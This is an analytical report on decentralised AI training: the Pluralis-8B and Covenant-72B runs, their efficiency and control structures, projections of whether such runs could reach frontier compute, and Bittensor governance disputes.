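Pluralis designed its run for much smaller machines. It had already trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers in 2025, and between 14 May and 23 June 2026 it trained a slightly larger one. The 2026 run used pipeline parallelism, with the model's layers divided into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines. Contributors could join the five middle stages, each of which also had four Pluralis machines.

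A contributor needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a short network delay. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips to show that the system could work without them. Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55 per cent used Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. The others had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card of similar design.

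Many of these cards were probably in servers that somebody owned or rented professionally, rather than in home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times more than a gaming PC, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 separate operators, so some operators ran several nodes.

More people wanted to take part than Pluralis would let in. It accepted about 60 contributor nodes at a time and reached this limit within two days of opening the run. Over the 40-day run, it received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once, typically after a wait of almost six hours. A popular run could therefore attract more hardware than it uses, but this evidence comes from a single run and only hundreds of addresses.

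The last stage was the slowest and held up the rest of the network. Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines to it because each one would have held another copy of that stage, and they expected the harm from drift between the copies to outweigh the extra speed.

Pluralis supplied a large part of the computing power. Its machines in the first and last stages made up 30 per cent of the total, measured by the maximum speed of the chips. It also had 20 machines in the middle stages. If these used the same cards as its other machines, Pluralis supplied about 56 per cent of the computing power and the contributors supplied the rest. Pluralis also trained alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 updates.

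### How efficient was it?

Nodes joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, but the network kept processing about 170,000 tokens per second. It slowed noticeably twice, once when one stage lost many of its machines and once when there were too few of the programs that send text through the network. At one point many contributors left at the same time and the training loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand updates without anyone stepping in.

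Avraham and colleagues measured efficiency as tokens processed per second divided by the combined maximum speed of all the chips. The network's efficiency was 63 per cent of the figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a conventional cluster of H100 chips, so it would need chips with about 1.6 times the combined maximum speed to process text at the same pace.

Graphics cards in the middle stages were busy less than half the time on average, compared with more than 80 per cent at the two ends. Avraham and colleagues kept spare capacity in the middle so that the run would not slow down when machines left. Above the minimum of 200 megabits per second, faster connections made no difference. Network delay seemed to matter more, as the machines with the longest delays processed about 40 per cent less than those with the shortest. Some of that difference was due to the cards, because machines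 with short delays more often had an L40S, the card that processed the most in this run.

These results show where a network of small machines loses speed. The run only partly shows whether such a network also makes the model worse.

### What the training loss does and does not measure

The final training loss was 2.41. For comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained the same design on a dedicated cluster of identical machines, where exchanges did not fail. That run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 updates, and its loss was slightly lower throughout. Slow, unreliable computers therefore raised the loss only slightly during that part of training.

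However, the model on the cluster used the same compressed activations, and its copies were averaged just as sparingly. If the compression made both models equally worse, the comparison would not reveal it. To measure that effect, someone would have to train an ordinary, uncompressed model of similar size on the same text. In a smaller test with 1 billion parameters, the loss matched that of a conventional run over about 10,000 updates, but Avraham and colleagues do not make clear whether the conventional model was compressed too.

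This gap also affects the efficiency figure, which counts tokens, not how much the model learned from them. Suppose, for illustration, that the compressed model needed 25 per cent more text to match an ordinary one. The network would then need chips with about twice the combined speed of the data centre's, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.

The final loss may also understate what the system can achieve. Pluralis scheduled the step size to shrink over 154,900 updates but stopped training after 60,000, when the steps were still nearly two thirds of their maximum size. Models usually improve noticeably as the steps become very small. The smaller Llama 2 7B also trained on four times as many tokens. Avraham and colleagues say they wanted to test the system rather than produce a leading model, and they judge the run by its loss instead of benchmark scores.

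Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a fairly large model, on powerful servers that each held a complete copy of it. Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a much smaller model, on small machines that each held only part of it. Nobody has yet shown publicly that thousands of small machines can train a large model together.

### Reinforcement learning, and a return to the data centre

INTELLECT-2 had far more nodes than any of the pre-training runs. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 of them generated attempts at problems. These nodes could use a slightly outdated version of the model, so they didn't have to wait for every update. The system also threw away sets of attempts in which no answer was better than the others, since the model could learn nothing from them. This further increased the share of the work done by the nodes that generated attempts, which used four times as much computing as the training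 nodes.

This run is the best evidence that hundreds of computers can contribute usefully to one model. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained. The run shows that a network can improve an existing model, but not whether a similar network could have produced that model.

Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives no reason for the choice, but sees the result as a step towards larger decentralised runs, since the same kind of reinforcement learning can also work across many sites. That may be right, but a company that specialises in decentralised training evidently preferred one cluster for its more ambitious model, even though reinforcement learning is the stage of training that suits slow connections best.

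### From a working model to a competitive one

The runs show that separate owners can pre-train a 72-billion-parameter model together over the internet, with strangers joining and leaving during training. Before Covenant-72B, this was a prediction from small experiments. It is much less certain that customers would choose such a model.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B only with older models such as Llama 2, not with any open model from 2026. Even Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, scored much higher on what is probably a similar exam. Cheng and colleagues reported 85.8 for it before their own fine-tuning, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B. The two teams tested their models separately, so the exact difference is unreliable, but it is too large to dismiss. The two models are the same size, so they would cost a customer about the same to run.

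Covenant-72B's chat version has other limits that its scores don't show. It can handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 English words, which is too few for long reports or large computer programs. Its developers also fine-tuned it without examples of step-by-step reasoning. Leading open models in 2026 can read much longer documents and have had extensive training in reasoning, so the published Covenant-72B is not a substitute for them. Covenant AI could add some of these abilities later, and is building a separate network for reinforcement learning.

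Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with more than 160 for the leading models in spring 2026. Its score is close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at about the same time with a similar amount of computing. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that decentralised training reduces quality only modestly. But INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, so it needs about seven times as much computing to generate each token, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller model. The difference in size comes partly from how each developer divided its computing between model size and the amount of training text, and a decentralised project could choose differently next time.

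The comparison also lacks costs, because neither Lidin and colleagues nor Avraham and colleagues report what their run cost in total, including payments to participants, the organisers' own machines and their engineers' time. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the participants' computing was cheap enough to offset the extra work of coordinating it. Covenant-72B might serve people who have lost access to a better model, but it is too far behind the leading companies' models to restrain their prices. Closing that gap would probably take far more computing power than any of these runs used.

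## Projections: could a decentralised run reach frontier scale

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In September 2026 its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. It used a little over a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B, the largest of the decentralised runs, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

### How long catching up would take

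Epoch AI found a gap of about the same size in December 2025 and projected when it might close. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

For a thousandfold gap, this gives log 1,000 ÷ log 4, or 5.0 years. Epoch AI's figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times. Decentralised runs would therefore catch up at the end of 2030 or in 2031. The trends alone only narrowly support Epoch AI's judgement that this won't happen this decade. That judgement depends more on whether networks can keep growing so fast.

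The twentyfold annual rate, which comes from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, is fragile. If the largest run at the end of that period used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the first used about 10¹⁸, which a single H100 chip could now do in under an hour. Growth from such a small start is a poor guide to future growth. The rate also depends on the dates used, since the same increase is about 19-fold a year over four and a half years but 14-fold over five. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had about fifteen months earlier, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. But two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large run could change it.

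The frontier figure is also uncertain, since companies seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". The closed models of 2026 have no comparable public estimate. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it had reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, when Covenant AI published its model. The gap between the two would then be about 3,000-fold.

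| Decentralised growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 3,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 4× | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 20× | 5× | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 20× | 6× | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 14× | 5× | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 10× | 5× | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 5× | 5× | never | never |

Some projects claim to be further along. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025, 48 per cent larger than Covenant-72B, and Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* describes distributed pre-training at a similar size. But the number of parameters doesn't show how much training a model received. Training a 107-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of INTELLECT-1's total.

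The same caution applies to plans. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an attempt to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. If every parameter were active for every token, and the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than fifty years at the average speed of the Covenant-72B run. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need much less compute, but the network would still have to grow far larger.

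Brukhman (2026), who invests in cryptocurrency projects, presents decentralised AI in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* as a third competitor that is gaining ground while attention is on the United States and China. Whether he is right depends on how many more chips a decentralised network can attract, which Epoch AI examines using three precedents.

### Folding@home and the volunteers

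Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. People lend it their computers to simulate how proteins move, which can help researchers find drugs. At its peak, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) that comes to:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is about 44 times Covenant-72B's total and roughly the compute used to train models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, but one twenty-fourth of Grok 4's. It is generous because Epoch AI assumes that peak computing power is sustained for 100 days. Applying Epoch AI's own rough sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 nodes reduces it to the equivalent of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gensyn, a start-up in this field, also cites Folding@home and similar projects as precedents. In those projects, however, each volunteer could work on a separate piece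 of the problem without exchanging data with the others every few minutes.

Volunteers lent their computers to medical research during an emergency, at little cost beyond electricity. An openly available model for medicine or science might attract some of the same goodwill. Volunteers would have less reason to help a start-up train a general-purpose model, especially if it intends to sell access.

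A single donor can support a large open model without any pooling of computing power. Open Athena, the organisation behind the open project Marin, announced a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens by December 2026. This would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

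### Bitcoin and the miners

Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $30 billion. It bases this on one mining company's estimate that each exahash per second of capacity (a billion billion guesses per second at the puzzle miners solve) costs $30 million to install. The whole network ran at about 943 exahashes per second, which gives $28 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

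Long also used Bitcoin as a precedent but measured it in electricity, at 17 gigawatts. This makes it look far more impressive, because AI hardware costs much more per watt than mining hardware. In its design for a 10-gigawatt training run, Epoch AI puts the servers at about $150 billion and the buildings at $90 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt. The mining company's assumptions imply about $2 billion per gigawatt. Matching Bitcoin's power consumption with AI chips would cost contributors around $400 billion.

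The Bitcoin protocol pays miners automatically, and anyone can verify a solution almost at once, whereas checking a contribution to training is slower and less certain. A mining machine also has no other use, so its owner keeps it running as long as the coins cover the electricity, while the owner of an AI chip can rent it to somebody else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. A decentralised network has to compete with such offers by paying contributors either from its model's income or in tokens that people buy because they expect that income.

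### The world's chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. A training run the size of Grok 4 takes about 100,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of those running, under Epoch AI's usual assumptions (100 days, 8-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent of maximum speed). Covenant-72B used up to 160 B200 chips at a time, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s.

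The world has enough chips for a decentralised frontier run, but getting their owners to lend them is difficult. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, but it doesn't measure how many are. Rising rental prices suggest otherwise, and hyperscalers own most of the chips. Owners of older chips, or of university clusters with quiet periods, have the best reasons to join because they would give up little income.

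The leading laboratories are also taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of it and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five, the same period in which decentralised networks would need to catch up.

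Limits on frontier growth could eventually help decentralised networks. A company that already uses most of the world's chips can expand only as fast as factories make more. Frontier developers will also find it harder to keep lengthening their training runs, and longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If frontier compute grew only threefold a year while the networks' compute kept growing twentyfold, a thousandfold gap would close in 3.6 years. If the networks' compute grew only fivefold a year, as it has recently, closing the gap would take more than 13 years.

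### How much room is left

Epoch AI concludes from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. With longer runs, they could then train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much computing power as now. Epoch AI infers that the current rate of growth could last three to six years.

The estimate of three to six years doesn't seem to follow. If decentralised runs grow twentyfold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Three to six years would be right if the runs grew fourfold a year, but that is the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the precedents are a fair guide to the limit, decentralised training would reach it by late 2028 at the latest, with the gap still open. By then, a frontier that started from Grok 4 at the end of 2025 and grew fivefold a year would be about fifteen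 times the size of the largest run that Bitcoin's equipment budget could buy.

The precedents may not be a fair guide, because a group of governments could choose to exceed Bitcoin's equipment budget. But Epoch AI's calculation supports its conclusion more strongly than Epoch AI claims.

### Would reinforcement learning help?

If frontier developers spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning, which works well over slow connections, more of the work becomes suitable for scattered machines. But with INTELLECT-2's proportions, updating the model would still take a fifth of the computing. For a reinforcement learning run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that fifth would be about 40 times the total computing used to train Covenant-72B.

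The nodes that generate attempts at problems also need the model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek v3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which would fill 28 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each. Downloading a full new version at 200 megabits per second, the minimum for Pluralis-8B, would take seven and a half hours. Asynchronous reinforcement learning usually still works with a model that is two to five updates old, so a node on that connection would fall too far behind in a fast-moving run unless it received compressed or partial updates.

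New data-centre chips have improved especially quickly at generating text. According to Epoch AI estimates reported in the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the total capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Agents work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory, so running them also depends on memory and on fast links between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips therefore supplied about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents but 50 per cent of the arithmetic. One GB300 can do an estimated eight times as much of this work as an H200, from the previous generation. These are calculated capacities, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 managed only about half of its estimate. Owners of the newest data-centre chips still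 have a growing advantage over people with older or consumer hardware.

Reinforcement learning is therefore limited less by the connections between machines and more by their hardware, so it suits a network of well-equipped institutions better than a network of homes. It also suits a large company, which can use capacity its customers leave idle at night.

### The same methods inside one company

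Large companies have trained models across several sites for years. Lockwood quotes Google's Thomas Kurian as saying that the company trained the first Gemini across multiple sites, with several clusters at each. Google arranged the chips in groups of 4,096, put a copy of the model on each group, and synchronised the copies between data centres. Epoch AI reports that Google later trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

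Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design shows how much further this could go. Each of its 23 sites (a dozen in Epoch AI's own summary) would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and processes a batch every 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange involves about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits), so the time to synchronise is:

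1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 0.024 seconds of delay in the fibre ≈ 0.22 seconds

Links of 6 petabits per second are 100 million times faster than a typical home upload and fifteen times faster than the network that Microsoft advertises. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $240 billion for the servers and buildings, so a company that can afford those doesn't need low-communication training to connect them.

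Nobody has publicly reported a run on this scale, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power for it. Extra sites require more permits and add more things that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than the links between sites allow. But a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid can take over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to spread out once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

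Low-communication methods give the same companies further advantages. Douillard writes that Google can use them to draw on idle computing wherever it is, including on older chips. The organisers of a decentralised network would hope to get the same kinds of chips cheaply.

The benefit also grows with the number of chips an owner has. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports simulations of chip failures in which dividing 150,000 chips into eight independent groups raised the share of useful work from 88 to 98 per cent. With 2.4 million chips, far more than any decentralised network has, the share doubled from 40 to 80 per cent.

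Even in one building, training runs become inefficient above a certain size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run, forty times the compute used to train Grok 4. Beyond it, chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Larger batches could raise the threshold to around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, so frontier developers may come to need it even for training at a single site.

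### Who gains more

Covenant-72B could not have been trained without low-communication methods, so these methods have narrowed the gap so far. They probably won't keep narrowing it, because they help with a shortage of power at any one site, which the leading companies may face, but not with the shortage of chips that limits decentralised networks. The gap in computing seems more likely to persist or widen over the next few years than to close.

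A thousandfold gap equals a little over four years of frontier growth. Epoch AI still expects decentralised models not to trail too far behind in quality, because better chips and training methods make each year's budget go further, though frontier developers benefit from those improvements too.

The most plausible route to a much larger run is for a few dozen institutions with substantial hardware to pool it. Suppose fifty universities or national computing centres wanted to match Grok 4 in 100 days. With constant synchronisation, each would need 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI's rule for the efficiency lost by adding nodes roughly doubles that to 4,300. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, each institution's share would cost about $20 million. Many governments could afford this, but the fifty would have to agree on one model, and the frontier would move another factor of five ahead for each year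 they spent negotiating.

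## Who controls existing decentralised networks

If fifty institutions pooled their computers, someone would still have to choose the model, admit the participants and judge their work. The companies behind the two largest recent public runs kept most of these decisions for themselves.

| Decision | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| What to train, and on which text | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
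| Who may join | Pluralis, through an admission server | anyone with suitable hardware |
| Whose work enters the model | Pluralis's machines, which did all the averaging | a validator, which ranks the updates |
| Who can stop the run | Pluralis | whoever runs the validator |
| Who has the complete weights | Pluralis | anyone, since Covenant AI published them |
| What contributors get | a score and a place in a public ranking | payment in Bittensor's currency |

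### Pluralis and its contributors

Pluralis's admission server, the Authorizer, gives every node it accepts a signed credential. Nodes check one another's credentials without contacting Pluralis each time they connect. But credentials soon expire, and Pluralis can remove a node by declining to renew its credential. It can also bar a person's whole identity, decide which part of the model each node works on, and change the entry requirements during a run.

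The run was open only because Pluralis chose to keep it open, but there is no sign that Pluralis used this power to keep out people it disliked. It never admitted about two thirds of the internet addresses that applied. Avraham and colleagues report that the server rejected 3.3 million requests, many of them repeated attempts by the same computers. It rejected 89 per cent of these because the run was full, and most of the rest because they were malformed.

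Pluralis also controlled how contributors' work entered the model. To keep the copies of a stage in sync, contributors sent part of their weights to Pluralis's machines, which calculated the averages and sent them back. Pluralis used its own machines for this because if a machine drops out while averaging, all the other nodes miss part of the update.

Pluralis could have stopped the run by switching off its own machines, because the first and last stages ran only on those. Contributors could not have stopped it even if they had all left, because Pluralis also had machines in the middle stages that could have kept the run going, though more slowly. Other people were also queuing to replace any contributors who left.

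Pluralis could assemble the whole model because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the weights every 500 updates. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which was true of a contributor with one node, since that node held only one stage, but not of Pluralis. They later write that "this run was not decentralized" and that it needed specific Pluralis nodes.

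### Covenant AI and its contributors

Covenant AI gave up more control. Participants did not need its approval to join, and they exchanged updates through their own storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large internet company. But whoever runs the validator that scores those updates can decide whose work counts. Cloudflare could also have interrupted the run by closing the accounts, though participants could have moved to one of the many other companies that sell storage.

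Covenant AI still chose the model's design and training text, and changed the training schedule during the run. But Lidin and colleagues published the final weights and several earlier versions under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. A group that disagreed with Covenant AI's decisions could continue training any of these versions elsewhere, if it had enough hardware. A Pluralis contributor who left with one stage of the model could not have done the same, because one stage is unusable on its own.

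Covenant AI did not control the money. Participants' payments came from Bittensor, and so did Covenant AI's own income from the network.

### How Bittensor distributes power

The Bittensor blockchain has its own currency, TAO, and consists of subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of AI work. Covenant AI trained its model on Subnet 3. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the amount of TAO that it has deposited or that other holders have entrusted to it.

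Bittensor sets a miner's score by finding the value with half of the stake on either side and cutting back scores far from it. A group with more than half of the stake can therefore decide which miners earn money. In early 2025, miners and validators each received 41 per cent of newly issued TAO, and the subnet's creator received the other 18 per cent.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied who held this stake. They collected 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets (accounts on the blockchain) in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. They used two standard measures of concentration:

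- The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average gap between two wallets picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if every wallet holds the same amount and close to 1 if a few of many wallets hold nearly everything.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if one wallet holds everything and 0.1 if ten wallets hold equal amounts.

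Suppose four wallets hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 TAO:

HHI = 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

Gini = 22.5 ÷ (2 × 25) = 0.45

The average gap of 22.5 covers all sixteen possible draws, including those that pick the same wallet twice. If 96 people then open wallets and leave them empty, the largest holder has as much power as before and the HHI is still 0.52, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98.

These are the averages across Bittensor's subnets:

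| | Gini | HHI | Share of the richest 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake, all wallets | 0.98 | 0.14 | 85 per cent |
| Stake, validators only | 0.98 | 0.09 | 65 per cent |
| Rewards, all wallets | 0.76 | 0.06 | 26 per cent |

A typical Bittensor subnet was controlled by a small group rather than one person. The HHI for validators, who cast the votes, was 0.09, which is what eleven validators with equal stakes would give. The Gini coefficient of 0.98 therefore overstates Bittensor's resemblance to the example in which one wallet held 70 per cent. Some subnets were much more concentrated, with the highest validator HHI at 0.47, equivalent to about two equal holders.

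Lui and Sun also calculated how many wallets would have to cooperate to control 51 per cent of a subnet's stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets would be enough, which means fewer than ten in a subnet with 1,000 wallets.

The number of people could be even smaller, because one person can own several wallets. But a validator may hold stake that belongs to many others. If those owners can easily move their stake elsewhere, the validator's power is less secure than its share suggests.

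Rewards followed stake more closely than quality. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators, while the correlation between miners' rewards and the trust scores validators gave them was only 0.10 to 0.30. Validators could also increase their stake by depositing the TAO they earned.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, whose own decentralised AI network competes with Bittensor for attention. Their data come from public records, so others can check the calculations. But the data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets, and seven months before Covenant-72B's training began, so stake in Subnet 3 may have been spread differently during the training run.

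### Other blockchains and Bitcoin's mining pools

Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023), in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?*, examined ten blockchains besides Bittensor where votes depend on stake, and found that a few validators held much of the voting power there too. On these blockchains, validators with a third of the votes can block transactions, and those with two thirds can rewrite the record. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of validators who together could reach such a threshold. With ten equal validators, it would be four for blocking transactions and seven for rewriting the record.

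Motepalli and Jacobsen propose counting the square root of each validator's stake instead of the full amount. In their data, this roughly doubled the number of validators needed to block transactions. Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts.

Large holders could get round either rule by splitting their money among several wallets. Under the square-root rule, a wallet with 10,000 coins has a weight of 100. If the owner divides the coins equally among 100 wallets, each has a weight of 10, for a total of 1,000. To prevent this, a network has to find out which wallets belong to the same person, which requires somebody to check identities, much as Pluralis's admission server does.

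In Bitcoin, influence depends on computing power rather than stake. Most miners join pools to get a steadier income, and each pool's operator coordinates their work. A few operators can therefore have a lot of influence even if thousands of people own the machines. Lui and Sun's benchmark for Bitcoin is that no single pool should have more than half of the computing power. A Bittensor subnet where one wallet holds most of the stake fails the equivalent test.

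Miners can leave a pool they distrust and point their machines at another, so a pool's share of computing power gives it weaker control than a validator gets from owning stake, which others can't take away. Control of mining also covers a narrower range of decisions. Whoever controlled a majority of Bitcoin's computing power could censor or reverse transactions but couldn't change what Bitcoin is for, whereas the people who judge contributions in a training network help determine what the model learns.

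### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after it published Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, blamed Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Dare said Steeves had been trying to regain control over Covenant AI's subnet after it became too big to manage.

Three people, known as the "triumvirate", jointly hold the keys for approving updates to Bittensor's network, an arrangement Bittensor has presented as distributed governance (Crowdfund Insider, *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”*, 2026). Dare alleged that Steeves controlled all three positions and made changes on his own. He also accused Steeves of suspending the new TAO that Covenant AI's subnets received. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the suspension cut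 off the company's income. Dare further alleged that Steeves had removed Covenant AI's moderation rights, downgraded its infrastructure without consultation, and sold TAO to put financial pressure on the company.

Steeves replied that his changes would create the first subnets able to run "headless", according to the news aggregator Particle News. His reply, as reported, defends the changes but doesn't address the alleged suspension of payments. The German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO noted on 10 April that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. TAO's value fell by 15 to 18 per cent after the announcement.

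The public evidence is mostly one side's account, relayed by the trade press, and Dare had an interest in blaming someone else for the split. But even if he is wrong about Steeves, it is a concern that three people could approve changes to Bittensor's rules when more than 120,000 wallets had taken part in the network by early 2025.

If Dare is right, control over payments was enough to drive out the team behind the network's best-known model, without anyone seizing its software or weights. Covenant AI lost its income from Bittensor, but the model was already public and remained usable.

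People close to Steeves then announced a new system in which ownership of a subnet would depend more on how much TAO someone had locked up. BTC-ECHO takes this as a sign that the existing rules may have been inadequate. The new system might make ownership more predictable and harder for a founder to override. But it would also favour a small group of rich holders if TAO is still as concentrated as it was in Lui and Sun's data.

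### Is central control only a stage?

Avraham and colleagues say they eventually want a protocol that works without central orchestration, so central control would be temporary, useful while the engineers find faults. Parts of their design support this aim. Nodes already check credentials and find one another without a central server, and Pluralis has published its code, so another group can start its own run. The newer version also roughly halves the memory needed for the first stage, which could let contributors run that stage themselves.

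Until February 2025, Bittensor's 64 largest validators decided how much of the new TAO each subnet received. Bittensor then replaced their votes with a system based on how much all holders stake in each subnet. In Lui and Sun's data, concentration within subnets also tended to fall as subnets aged, although it levelled off after about six months at an HHI of 0.08, equivalent to about twelve holders with equal shares. But according to the trade press, three people still held the keys for network updates in April 2026.

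Bitcoin has run without a founder since its anonymous creator withdrew in 2011. It is an imperfect precedent for training because it can keep working under nearly the same rules for years, while a training network needs new designs, data and spending for every model to stay competitive. Without a founder or company, participants would need another way to decide on these.

Some of the reasons for central control may also persist. After Pluralis opened its run to contributors, its own machines took nine to ten times as long to read and write the records that nodes use to coordinate, though these delays later settled. Pluralis kept the averaging on its own machines because they were more reliable. A company will always have a reason to postpone handing such tasks to strangers, because doing so makes the run slower or riskier.

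A simple test of progress is whether training would continue if the founding company switched off its machines, and Pluralis-8B's training would have stopped at once.

### Weights that nobody can take away

Pluralis's researchers have also designed a way to stop participants from taking a copy of the model (*Unextractable Protocol Models*). It is meant to protect the income that Long wants contributors to share, since they can't charge for a model that any participant can copy and give away.

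Splitting the model into stages gives some protection against copying, since each node sees only one stage. But a participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly until it had copied every stage. To prevent this, the network regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages. The changes cancel out within the running model, but stages copied at different times don't work together.

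Suppose a model's first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, so the model multiplies by 12. The network picks a random number, say 5. It multiplies the first weight by 5 and divides the second by 5, which gives 15 and 0.8. The model still multiplies by 12. Next it picks 2, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. Someone who copied the first stage before this second change and the second stage after it has 15 and 0.4, which make 6 instead of 12. Real models use large grids of random numbers, so the mismatch is far harder to correct.

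In tests, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the quality of two small open models. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3 per cent. Repairing a collection of mismatched copies of every stage took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. That would stop most participants, but if training cost $1 billion, a large competitor could save up to $400 million this way. All the tests ran on single machines, with models of about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how well the method works over the internet.

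The protection also depends on no participant having a large share of the nodes. Participants can convert weights across one change, so an attacker needs copies of all the stages from within three consecutive steps. If the network reassigns nodes at random, the chance of getting them in any three steps is:

(1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S

Here p is the attacker's share of the nodes, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. Suppose there are ten stages with five copies each, and the weights change every 30 seconds. An attacker with 1 per cent of the nodes would have roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of success in a year. An attacker with 5 per cent would almost certainly succeed within a day.

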